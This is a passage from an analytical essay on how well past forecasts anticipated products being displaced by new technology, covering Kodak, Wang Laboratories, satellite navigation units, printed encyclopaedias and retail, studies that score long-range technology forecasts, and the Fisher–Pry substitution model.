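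The better-known forecast dates from 1981, when Sony demonstrated an electronic still camera. One of Kodak's largest photofinishing retailers asked Vince Barabba, then Kodak's head of market intelligence, whether it should worry. Barabba's team studied the cost of the equipment, the quality of the pictures, and how well cameras, screens and printers worked together. They concluded that digital photography could replace film, but that Kodak had roughly ten years to prepare. This account comes from a book Barabba published thirty years later, and most readers learned of it through his colleague Mui. It fits what the archives show about the company, but neither his version nor Mui's is based on the study itself.

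Mui calls the study remarkably accurate. It was right if "ten years" meant that film was safe until at least 1991, but about ten years early if it meant that film would be in trouble soon after that. In 1991 Kodak's new digital camera for professionals cost at least $20,000, and the company sold 974 cameras in the series in four years. World sales of digital cameras did not reach a million a year until 1999. A company that prepared on the ten-year schedule would have had a factory and a sales force ready before the customers appeared.

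Kodak had also misjudged a smaller market. In 1958 it sold $30 million worth of Verifax office copiers, which used coated paper and messy chemicals. Paul Barbee, one of its sales managers, worked out from Kodak's offices that a company needed one copier for every 100 employees, and predicted that the world would eventually have a million. Xerox introduced a plain-paper copier the next year. Barbee correctly expected enormous demand for copying, but he did not account for a better machine in his estimate, and most of the money went to Xerox.

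### Why the warning did not save Kodak

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, writes in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that senior managers knew perfectly well what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. This knowledge did not help Kodak much, for three reasons.

Digital cameras were a much worse business than film. Making colour film meant coating plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals in the dark as it moved at 300 feet a minute, and only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. A digital camera used chips that suppliers would sell to anybody, so a good engineer could buy the parts and assemble one. Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005 but made very little money from those cameras.

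Film production was also hard to scale down. Suppose a coating plant costs $60 million a year to run, however much it makes, and materials cost 50 cents a roll. Each roll then costs $1.10 if the plant makes 100 million a year, but $2.90 if it makes 25 million. Kodak could not simply make a large batch and store it, because film expires. Shih remembers one type of film whose annual sales were less than a single production run.

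The third problem was that shops, which had made large profits from developing and printing, had no reason to stay loyal to Kodak when that work declined. Shih concedes that management did not fully see what digital cameras would do to printing. This failure of foresight showed in 2007, when Kodak staked its recovery on home inkjet printers, partly because of industry forecasts that people would print more and more of their digital pictures. Apple released the iPhone that year, and people began viewing and sharing photographs on their phones, which hurt both printers and digital cameras.

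Shih helped run Kodak and has a stake in the view that nobody could have saved it. Others blame management. Sturchio (2020), in *Festschrift*, describes a conservative culture that responded slowly, though most of that research dates from 1985. Kamal Munir, who interviewed Kodak executives, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The rise and fall of Kodak's moment* that the company first ignored digital photography and then derided it. A former Kodak engineer, commenting on Shih's article, writes that before 1997 the strategy was to expand the digital business only where it would not reduce film sales.

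The archives support Shih's view that Kodak knew film would decline. From the early 1980s, Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology, and one securities analyst complained of a "10-year panic in electronic photography" that was costing $200 million to $400 million a year. Shih explains that outsiders thought otherwise because managers avoided discussing film's decline in public, for fear that shops would stop giving it shelf space. A company's public confidence is therefore poor evidence of what its managers expect.

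It is less clear whether Kodak could have used the knowledge better. Film stayed highly profitable throughout the 1990s, so every alternative looked bad by comparison. Fujifilm lost the same market and survived by using its chemistry in other products. Kodak had tried something similar in 1988, when it bought Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion. The three sale prices that Vinokurova and Kapoor list for 1994 total about $6.2 billion, though Mui reports that Kodak sold Sterling in pieces for about half of what it had paid. The debt from the purchase was a heavy burden, and the drug business might have needed another ten years to pay off, but the venture was not the fiasco that people often describe.

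### Wang Laboratories

An Wang, a physicist who had worked on early computer memory, built Wang Laboratories, a company whose products were displaced twice. In the mid-1960s it sold desktop electronic calculators to scientists and engineers. The first model used logarithms, as a slide rule does. The calculators cost well over a thousand dollars each and brought in most of the company's revenue.

Wang wrote in his 1986 autobiography, *Lessons*, that cheaper chips would clearly turn calculators into a commodity, so his company had to move into something else. A memoir written fifteen years later is weak evidence of foresight, but the product dates support his account. The company launched its first word processor in 1971 and a small business computer in 1973, while it could still sell calculators at a good price. By 1975, the calculator price war had bankrupted Bowmar, a leading American maker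 of pocket calculators.

Wang's word processors let a typist correct a letter on the screen instead of retyping it, and by the early 1980s they were standard equipment in large offices. The company's annual revenue passed $2 billion in 1984. By then IBM had been selling its personal computer for three years, and programs such as WordStar already did word processing on small computers. Wang had released its own personal computer in 1982, but it could not run software written for IBM's. Wang's revenue kept growing until 1988, when it reached about $3 billion. The company lost more than $400 million the next year and filed for bankruptcy in August 1992.

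The threat from cheap calculators was easier for Wang to see than the threat from personal computers. Cheap calculators were plainly the same kind of product as Wang's, and their price was in every advertisement. Offices bought personal computers for spreadsheets, then found that the same machines could write letters, though at first less well than a Wang. A manager who watched only the makers of word processors would have noticed nothing wrong for several years. Wang also had less to gain from noticing the second threat, because responding in 1982 would have meant undercutting a business worth more than a billion dollars a year, while the one it was giving up in 1971 was worth tens of millions.

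An Wang's record of one success and one failure is also what we would expect from someone with no particular gift for forecasting, so it doesn't show that he had foresight and then lost it. If each call were a coin toss, half of all founders who made two calls would have the same record.

### Satellite navigation units

In October 2009 Google announced free spoken directions for phones running its Android software. Garmin and TomTom, which sold navigation units for car dashboards, lost about 16 and 21 percent of their share value that day. Investors can badly misjudge such news, as they did when they sold gas shares in 1878 on reports of Thomas Edison's electric lamp. But those who sold in 2009 were right to expect a decline. Revenue from Garmin's car and mobile division fell from about $2.5 billion in 2008 to less than $0.9 billion in 2016.

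In 1996 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission ordered phone companies to provide a way to locate people who called emergency services. Companies that chose to do this through the handset had to put the technology in 95 percent of their customers' phones by the end of 2005. Someone who read those rules could have predicted that most Americans would soon carry a phone that could determine its own location. By 2006 Verizon was selling spoken directions on its phones for about $10 a month.

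Garmin also anticipated competition from phones. In January 2008, almost two years before Google's announcement, it unveiled a navigation phone, the nüvifone. The phone went on sale in October 2009, the same month that Google made navigation free, and Garmin gave up on it about a year later. TomTom had prepared by buying the mapmaker Tele Atlas for €2.9 billion in 2008. That purchase made sense if maps stayed scarce and expensive, but Google had started making its own maps.

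Hardly anyone had expected Google to offer phone navigation for free. At $10 a month, phone navigation would have cost $120 a year, about as much as a cheap dashboard unit that needed no subscription, so many drivers would have kept buying the unit. Making it free made the choice easy for anyone who already owned a phone that had it. Google could charge nothing because it earned its money from advertising and was not trying to profit from navigation. A forecaster who compared the costs of the two products would have missed this.

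Garmin itself did well. It already made equipment for aircraft, boats and hikers, and it expanded into sports watches. Its total revenue passed the 2008 level in 2019 and was far above it by 2024. Garmin was probably lucky to have several other products that phones replaced less easily than its largest one, though it also made good use of them.

### Printed encyclopaedias

Encyclopædia Britannica sold about 120,000 printed sets in the United States in 1990, its best year. In 1994 it sold around 51,000. It printed 12,000 sets of its 2010 edition, and had sold about 8,000 of them when it announced in March 2012 that it would stop publishing in print.

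Most of the decline in printed encyclopaedia sales came before Wikipedia, which is often credited with causing it, began in January 2001. CD-ROMs contributed more. Microsoft released Encarta in 1993, with text from a cheap encyclopaedia that Funk & Wagnalls had sold in supermarkets. Encarta soon cost less than $100, and many buyers got it free with a new computer, while a set of Britannica cost around $1,500. The main cause may have been the computer itself rather than Encarta. Many parents had bought encyclopaedias to help their children at school, and in the 1990s they could buy a computer for that purpose instead, whether or not anyone opened the encyclopaedia that came with it.

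Britannica knew about CD-ROM encyclopaedias earlier than almost anyone. Its subsidiary Compton's published a multimedia one in 1989, four years before Encarta. Britannica put its main work online and on disc in 1994, but the disc at first cost about $1,200, because a price near Encarta's would have ruined its door-to-door salespeople, who earned several hundred dollars on each printed set. Like Kodak, the company had the new product but could not sell it without losing most of its income.

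Britannica survived as a smaller company. By 2012 the printed set brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue, and most of the rest came from teaching materials for schools. Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009, after Wikipedia had displaced it much as Encarta had displaced printed encyclopedias. World Book still prints a new edition for schools and libraries, so the category has not vanished, but it has lost nearly all its demand.

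Phones and computers, which people were buying anyway, replaced satellite navigation units and encyclopaedias. Someone who already owns a phone or a computer pays little or nothing extra for directions or an encyclopaedia, so a specialised product can lose even if it is better. Phones also replaced Kodak's digital cameras once every phone had a camera. A forecaster could therefore look for specialised products whose job a widely owned device is about to do at no extra charge. However, many products that fitted this description survived. Phones have shown the time for thirty years, and people still buy watches, including Garmin's.

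### The shops that stayed open

From about 1995, many people in the technology industry expected online shopping to destroy physical retail. In Hardcore Software's *Death of Software. Nah*, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, recalls a technology conference where the audience treated Walmart's chief executive as the head of a doomed company. Walmart instead let customers order online and collect from its shops, and it is now worth about a trillion dollars.

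Official sales figures support Sinofsky's main point, though he gives none himself. The U.S. Census Bureau put online sales at about 16 percent of American retail sales in 2024, almost thirty years after the predictions began. Most of the rest still took place at physical premises, including car dealers and petrol stations. Walmart's annual revenue rose from $94 billion in the financial year ending January 1996 to $681 billion in the year ending January 2025.

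The essay names no one who predicted the death of retail in 1995, so this claim also rests on recollection. Later, in January 2013, the investor Marc Andreessen told the news site PandoDaily that "retail guys are going to go out of business". Clifford Stoll made the opposite mistake in *Newsweek* in February 1995, when he mocked online shopping and pointed out that the local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

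Andreessen was right that online sales would grow enormously, and Stoll was right that most shopping would stay in shops for a long time. The prediction that shops would die out failed mainly because it treated all retail alike. Blockbuster, a video-rental chain, went bankrupt in 2010, and Borders, a chain of bookshops, closed in 2011. Books, films and music are easy to sell online because they are light or can be downloaded, and buyers know exactly what they are getting. Fresh food and petrol are harder to sell online. A forecaster who had considered each kind of shop separately would have done much better than either the enthusiasts or the sceptics.

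Sinofsky uses the case to argue that AI will not kill software either. The essay also appeared on the Substack newsletter of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. Sinofsky has been a board partner there, and the firm has invested heavily in software companies. The argument may still be sound, but Sinofsky picks examples that suit it. Personal computers, retail and media are all broad sectors that grew. Someone who picked slide rules, photographic film and encyclopaedias could argue the reverse just as easily.

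### The cases compared

| Product | Technology known beforehand? | Named as a victim? | Date | Did knowing help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rules | Yes, desktop calculators from the early 1960s | Hemmi saw lost sales from 1964; K&E's study reportedly missed it | No dated forecast found | No for the product |
| Photographic film | Yes, prototype in 1975 | Yes, by 1978 | The 2000s, right; ten years from 1981, early or right depending on the reading | Little; Kodak went bankrupt in 2012 |
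| Wang's calculators | Yes | Yes, according to the founder's memoir | Early enough to act | Yes |
| Wang's word processors | Yes, on small computers by the early 1980s | Wang responded in 1982, with an incompatible machine | Sales peaked in 1988 | No; bankrupt in 1992 |
| Satellite navigation units | Yes, on phones by 2006 | Garmin announced its own phone in 2008 | About right; the free price was the surprise | Not for the units; Garmin had other products |
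| Printed encyclopaedias | Yes, on CD-ROM by 1989 | Britannica's own subsidiary sold the substitute | Sales peaked in 1990 | Partly; the firm survived without print |
| Physical shops | Yes | Yes, wrongly | "Imminent" in 1995 | Walmart adapted and grew |

In every row of the table, the technology was known, usually for years, before sales collapsed or failed to collapse, so displacement does not always come from a technology nobody knew about. These cases do not show that a known substitute is a good warning sign, because the shops also faced one and survived. The table has six collapses and one survivor because the cases were selected by outcome, so any collapse rate calculated from them would be meaningless.

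The choice of cases also makes the forecasters look better than they may have been. Historians searched Kodak's archives because Kodak failed, and found a forecast from 1978 that had come true. Few people search a healthy company's files for old predictions of its ruin. There may be hundreds of equally careful predictions about products that still sell well, and if so, Kodak's forecasters are much less remarkable. These cases also cannot show how often a firm that acts on a warning does better than one that ignores it. Wang acted in 1971 and prospered, but other companies must have abandoned sound businesses because of threats that never arrived, and hardly anyone writes about them.

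## The accuracy of past long-range technology forecasts

The forecasts in Kodak's archives came to light because Kodak failed. It is fairer to judge forecasters by scoring every prediction in a published book or report after its date has passed, including the ones nobody remembers. Only a few researchers have done this for technology forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and they found accuracy rates ranging from 14 to 76 percent.

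### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). An innovation passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true.

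*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) found about 45 of 100 forecasts to be accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to home receivers. The worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

Albright also sorted the entries into nine fields. About 80 percent of those in computers and communication were right, against 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright argues that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This is plausible, but some of the computing entries were also easy, because American companies were already buying thousands of computers and could be expected to buy more.

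The score also depends on who judges the forecasts. Rantanen (2007) counted only about 20 of the 100 as having happened by 2000. The economist John Kay, in *The future is not what it used to be*, agrees that Kahn and Wiener did well on electronics and badly on most other things. But he says they failed to anticipate personal computers and expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine. Yet entry 84 is home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether those count as personal computers.

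Muehlhauser accepted Albright's marks and examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates behind their main list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range, from 1 to 5 to 5 to 1, corresponds to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If everything on the main list was likelier than that, they should have expected at least 83 of its 100 forecasts to come true, and about 45 did. Calling an innovation very likely is a prediction, although Kahn and Wiener denied that their book was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

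### Products that the forecasters did not name

Several of the predicted innovations that arrived replaced existing products. Home video recording, entry 70, almost ended the use of home-movie film in the 1980s. Fax machines replaced telex, and pocket calculators, which fit an entry about personal electronic equipment, replaced the slide rule. In each case, Kahn and Wiener described the new technology but did not name the product it would replace.

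Kahn and Wiener came closest with a single entry that predicted personal pagers and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". They did not say that phones would replace pagers, but mobile phones later took nearly all of the pager's customers.

They had set out to list innovations, so this is a gap rather than a mistake. The same may be true of the Keuffel & Esser study of that year. A manager who sold home-movie film could still have read entry 70 as a warning, since it obviously met the same need. But a car maker who read the list the same way would have worried about personal flying platforms. More than half of the entries were wrong, so a firm that acted on every one would mostly have prepared for things that never came.

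In 2001 a panel of heart specialists and scientists estimated how likely various breakthroughs were to be in widespread use by 2021. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) reports that the panel's median estimate was 100 percent that magnetic resonance scans would replace coronary catheterization, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries to take X-rays. A second panel, which met in 2017 and 2018, marked this forecast as incorrect but added that a different kind of scan was already replacing catheterization in some specialist hospitals. The first panel had therefore identified a product that was under threat, but it was certain about the wrong technology and expected far more displacement than had occurred.

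This is a single case, but it shows that someone can foresee what will be displaced without foreseeing the capability that will displace it. An investor who avoided makers of catheterization equipment would have been partly right, but one who bought shares in magnetic resonance companies for the same reason would have been wrong.

### Why the scores differ so much

Three later studies covered other collections of forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) graded about 300 technology forecasts for the U.S. Defense Department. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy later commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) from Mullins, who had co-written the first study. It applied the same rule to long-range forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology. *Long-Term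 Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) graded predictions from the 1990s about the military equipment of 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from one book | 33 years | Eight experts' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Short and long | It happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
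| Mullins | 423, from 16 documents | 10 to 36 years | It happened close to the predicted date | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from five sources | 20 to 30 years | Army scientists judged that a working system existed | 76% |

Much of the difference comes from the standard for counting a forecast as correct. For a forecast made in 1995 that a technology would arrive in 2020, Fye and Mullins would allow an error of seven and a half years either way, which is 30 percent of the horizon. Kott and Perconti would require only that the technology exist by 2020. If it arrived in 2003, the forecast would be correct by Kott and Perconti's standard but wrong by Fye and Mullins's.

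Kott and Perconti also counted a technology as realized even if it was barely used. It was enough for any technologically developed country to have a prototype that had passed its trials, a product on sale, or equipment in experimental service. They deliberately ignored adoption, because whether an army buys a weapon depends on wars and politics. This is a sensible way to test foresight about capability, but their 76 percent figure does not measure foresight about markets. Some of their sources also contradicted each other. One predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another predicted that there would be none on the ground or in the air, so one of the two would probably be counted as correct whatever happened.

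Their results do support Albright on one point. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. Three studies with different forecasts and different judges agree on this, which makes it one of the better-supported findings in the field. In forecasting the end of a software market, the technology's capabilities may be easier to predict than the other factors.

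The evidence is much less clear on how quickly accuracy falls with time. Fye and co-authors found a large drop, from 38 to 14 percent, even though the rule is more generous to long forecasts in absolute terms. But Mullins found no such drop, with about a third of forecasts right at 10 years, at 11 to 20 years and at more than 20 years. Easier subjects in the later study don't explain the difference, since 37 percent of its technology forecasts were right. The most likely explanation is that the two studies used different documents. Open Philanthropy chose those for the later study partly for their analytical rigour.

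Mullins also estimated that random guesses would be right 21 percent of the time under the same rule. Forecasts that extended numerical trends were right 49 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion were right 17 percent of the time. Mullins's test could not support the conclusion that every method beat guessing, because Mullins tested only whether each method was worse than guessing and treated a lack of evidence for this as a sign that the method was better. This flaw hardly matters for the trend forecasts, given their large margin over guessing, but it does matter for the expert forecasts, which scored below the estimate for guessing.

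The comparison between trend and expert forecasts is also weak because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study, published by the RAND Corporation in 1964, and half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report. NASA was predicting the progress of technologies that it was helping to build. Trend forecasts may therefore appear more accurate than expert forecasts only because one report was better than the other.

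Forecasts about the economy were less accurate than those about any other subject. Only 17 of 91 were right, slightly fewer than guessing would give. Mullins suggests this may be partly because just over half of the 91 came from scenario exercises, one of the less successful methods. Many of the forecasts concerned national economies rather than particular products, but a forecast of how much revenue an industry will lose is also an economic forecast.

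Both studies found that predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late. However, Mullins could calculate the error only for events that had happened, which excluded more than two-fifths of the 423 forecasts. If we count predictions that never came true as too early, the forecasters were heavily biased towards expecting things too soon.

### Probabilities over 25 years

Hardly any of these old forecasts included a probability. The best exception is a set of political forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers with what had happened by 2022.

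They used a measure called the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick at random one case in which the event happened and one in which it did not. Then

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability})$$

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On nuclear weapons, as Tetlock and colleagues report, the specialists scored 0.98 at the shortest horizon and still scored 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Borders were harder, and there the specialists had no advantage. Even at five years, the score was only 0.86.

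These are remarkable results for forecasts made 25 years ahead, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. AUC also measures only the order of the probabilities. Someone who gave 90 percent to every country that later built a nuclear weapon and 80 percent to every other country would score a perfect 1, even though those probabilities imply that most countries would build one.

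The countries that might plausibly want a bomb were also few and familiar in 1988. By contrast, a forecaster has to think of a market before ranking it, and Felin and colleagues' argument implies that any list of markets will be incomplete. Still, the study suggests that experts might be able to rank a given set of products by their risk of displacement over 25 years, even without being able to predict when any of them would be displaced, though nobody seems to have tested this.

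### How much such records can teach

Muehlhauser (2019) searched for studies of past long-range forecasts for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. One reason is vague wording, as in this forecast from 1964: "In 2000, general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available." This could mean one vaccine against everything, or wide access to several vaccines, which doctors already had in 1964. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 percent too high. But even precise forecasts can be impossible to check if the statistics they refer to no longer exist.

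The lack of probabilities is just as serious a problem. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is extremely well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each, but very poorly calibrated if they were 90 percent sure. More recent exercises ask for probabilities. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tournament, held in 2022, but the tournament's long-run questions will take decades to settle.

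Muehlhauser's most damaging objection is that there is usually nothing to compare the forecasts with. Nobody polled ordinary engineers in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether the book's 45 correct forecasts showed special foresight or whether the engineers would have done as well. Mullins' figure of 21 percent was meant to provide such a comparison, but Muehlhauser does not find it convincing. One small exercise from 1981, cited by Kott and Perconti, can be compared with chance. It took 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were right, and someone tossing coins would get at least 13 right only about one time in twenty.

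Past forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. None of the studies used an experiment that could show why some forecasts were better than others. Muehlhauser's pessimistic conclusion was inconvenient for his employer, Open Philanthropy, which would have liked to find that long-range forecasts could guide its grants.

Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, took a more favorable view of similar evidence in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned the research group Arb to collect predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so they were not selected for the accuracy of their predictions. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear result, Asimov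 got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. One of Asimov's more impressive predictions, made in 1964, was that people in 2014 would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books.

Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one might expect of thoughtful people who tried. He also argues that being overconfident, as Kahn and Wiener were, differs from being unable to make interesting predictions that often come true. The distinction is fair, and a reader can correct for overconfidence by trusting the forecaster less.

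Arb also recorded which predictions were purely about what technology would be able to do. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the ones about how technology would affect the economy or culture.

| Author | Capability: right | Economy and culture: right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

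All three were better at predicting the technology than its effects. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, and the table omits predictions that Arb found ambiguous, including eight of Asimov's about capability. But *Futurism's Track Record*, an online comment whose author had tracked down many old predictions, reports a similar impression that futurists did fairly well on what would be feasible, were often too optimistic about dates, and showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. Forecasting displacement requires predicting both the technology and its effects.

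How impressive the scores are depends on how hard the predictions were. Arb rated difficulty too, but people who grew up with smartphones can't easily judge how strange Asimov's telephone sounded in 1964, and hindsight bias would make his successes look easier than they were. The marks are also open to dispute. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years, and the first person flew in space in 1961, but one reader who replied to Karnofsky pointed out that Arb had marked the prediction wrong.

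Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy, with 10 percent right for Patrick Dixon, 7 percent for Ray Kurzweil and 3 percent for Michio Kaku. Kurzweil has claimed 86 percent accuracy for his own predictions. Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited in support of that claim, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the predictions were graded. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil, which found roughly equal numbers of true and false predictions for 2009 but nearly three times as many false as true for 2019.

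Albright's advice to look for sustained trends works only if the forecaster measures the trend honestly and asks what is causing it. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year annually. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not speeding up. Luu also found that people with deep knowledge of one field predicted better, but Luu chose those people from memory, which tends to favor people known for being right.

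Marking forecasts takes less work now than it did then. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had OpenAI's language models extract and mark predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The models gave the same mark as Arb for seven of the ten predictions that both had found. The trial was very small and its models are long outdated, but it suggests that researchers could soon mark many thousands of old forecasts. A computer can apply a vague standard more consistently than a panel can, but the standard would still be vague.

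### Technologies that nobody predicted

Nearly all these studies start from a list of predictions and ask how many came true. Forecasters therefore lose nothing for a technology they never mentioned. Suppose that *H* predictions come true, *F* turn out false, and *M* important developments occur that nobody on the list predicted. There are then two different scores:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H}{H+F} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{H}{H+M}$$

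The percentages from Albright, Fye, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti are all hit rates or close to hit rates. Someone who made a single safe prediction could have a hit rate of 100 percent and almost no coverage. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this problem and write that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears.

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, counted omissions as well as successful picks. The magazine *Technology Review* picked ten "breakthrough" technologies in 2001 and in each year from 2003 to 2005. By about 2015, only four of the 40 (10 percent) had annual sales above $10 billion. Funk also found eight technologies that had passed that mark but were not on the lists, including smartphones, cloud computing, tablet computers and social networking. The lists therefore included at most 4 of 12, or a third,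 of the technologies that passed it. The actual share could be lower because Funk did not try to find every omission.

The comparison is a little unfair to the magazine. It chose only ten technologies a year, and its editors may have thought smartphones too familiar, since early models were already on sale in 2003. Sales are also a crude measure of importance. Still, the omissions were large. By Funk's figures, smartphones alone had sales of $400 billion in 2015, and they had by then taken most of the market for car navigation units. A manager at Garmin, which made those units, would have found only one entry about mobile phones in all four lists, on viruses that infect them.

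The medical study is the other exception. Shekelle and Goldman judged 15 of the 17 forecasts from 2001 to be at least roughly right, and counted three missed innovations. Both figures depend on generous rules. The panel's forecast that a breakthrough was unlikely counted as a success if the breakthrough had not arrived and research was still under way. For heart disease, the judges proposed 11 omissions, but only two got the two-thirds vote needed to count. More might have counted under a simple majority.

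Counting the technologies that forecasters missed is hard because someone has to decide which ones deserved a forecast. The smartphone could count as one omission, or its camera, map, music player and payment functions could each count separately. The count can also depend on hindsight, since nobody in 2003 had a list of the technologies that would matter in 2015.

Studying displacement avoids part of this difficulty, because the products at risk already exist when the forecaster writes. A researcher could take a random sample of products from a 1967 mail-order catalogue, record which had lost nearly all their sales by 2000, and search for what forecasters had said about each one. The sample would include products that collapsed, such as home-movie cameras and slide rules, and products that survived, such as bicycles and saucepans. The researcher could then count both the collapses that nobody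 predicted and the predicted collapses that never happened.

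## Statistical models of improvement and replacement

Mullins graded old forecasts and found that those extending a numerical trend did much better than those based on expert opinion. A statistical model also extends a trend, but the forecaster has to fix the rule for extending it beforehand. Two people who apply the same rule to the same data then get the same forecast, and they can estimate its likely error.

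### Replacement along an S-shaped curve

John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, proposed the best-known model of replacement in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They assumed that a new product which has won a few percent of a market will go on to win nearly all of it. They also assumed that the percentage growth of its share is proportional to the share the old product still holds. If *f* is the new product's share and *k* is a constant, then

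$$\frac{df}{dt} = k f(1-f), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{f}{1-f} = C e^{kt}$$

The ratio *f*/(1−*f*) is the new product's sales divided by the old product's. It grows by the same percentage every year, so its logarithm follows a straight line that is easy to extrapolate. The new product's share, *f*, follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 percent.

Fisher and Pry checked 17 replacements, including detergent for soap and plastic for leather, and found that most of the points lay close to such lines. The speeds varied greatly. Detergent took about eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the Japanese market, but they estimated 58 years for synthetic rubber in the United States. A forecaster can therefore assume the same curve shape for a new product but has to measure its speed.

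Suppose that an automatic bookkeeping service has 2 percent of small-business accounts one January and 4 percent the next. The ratio rises from 0.0204 to 0.0417, or 2.04-fold. It has to reach 1 for the service to hold half the market, which is 49 times its starting value, and that takes

$$\frac{\ln 49}{\ln 2.04} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

from the first reading. The answer depends heavily on the second reading:

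| Second reading | Yearly growth of the ratio | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.78-fold | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| 4% | 2.04-fold | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 4.5% | 2.31-fold | 4.7 | 7.3 |

A survey of 1,000 businesses would have a standard error of about 0.6 points at a share of 4 percent, so errors of this size are normal. A few more annual readings narrow the range, but waiting for each one shortens the warning time by a year.

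The old product's sellers may notice nothing during those years. If the whole market grows at a rate *g*, their sales grow at *g* − *kf* and keep rising until *f* reaches *g*/*k*. In the bookkeeping example, with a market growing by 10 percent a year, their sales peak when the newcomer has about 13 percent of accounts, almost three years after the first reading. Until then, someone who tracked only the established firms' revenue would see a healthy business. This may partly explain why Wang Laboratories' revenue kept growing for seven years after IBM introduced its personal computer.

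The model cannot predict the speed of replacement before replacement starts. A share of zero gives a ratio of zero, which has no logarithm and is consistent with any speed. Kodak's forecasters could not have drawn the line in 1978, because nobody was selling digital cameras yet. Very small shares are not much more useful, because the first buyers are often enthusiasts and many products never reach other buyers.

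Fisher and Pry's assumption that replacement runs to completion is also weaker than their 17 straight lines suggest. They studied replacements that were already well under way, so their sample excluded products that reached 3 percent and then faded. Some of their own cases later reversed. Margarine had been replacing butter, but by the mid-2000s Americans were again eating more butter than margarine. Natural rubber, which synthetic rubber was supposed to replace, still supplies nearly half the world's rubber.

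With AI, it is often hard to define the total market from which to calculate a share. Nobody publishes how many programming questions people ask chatbots, so no one could have calculated chatbots' share of all programming questions while Stack Overflow's share was falling. Where a share can be calculated, it may measure the wrong thing. The share of American software investment that went to in-house development fell slightly between 2022 and 2025, so a Fisher–Pry line fitted to those figures would show purchased software replacing software that firms build for themselves.

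### Falling costs and the size of the error

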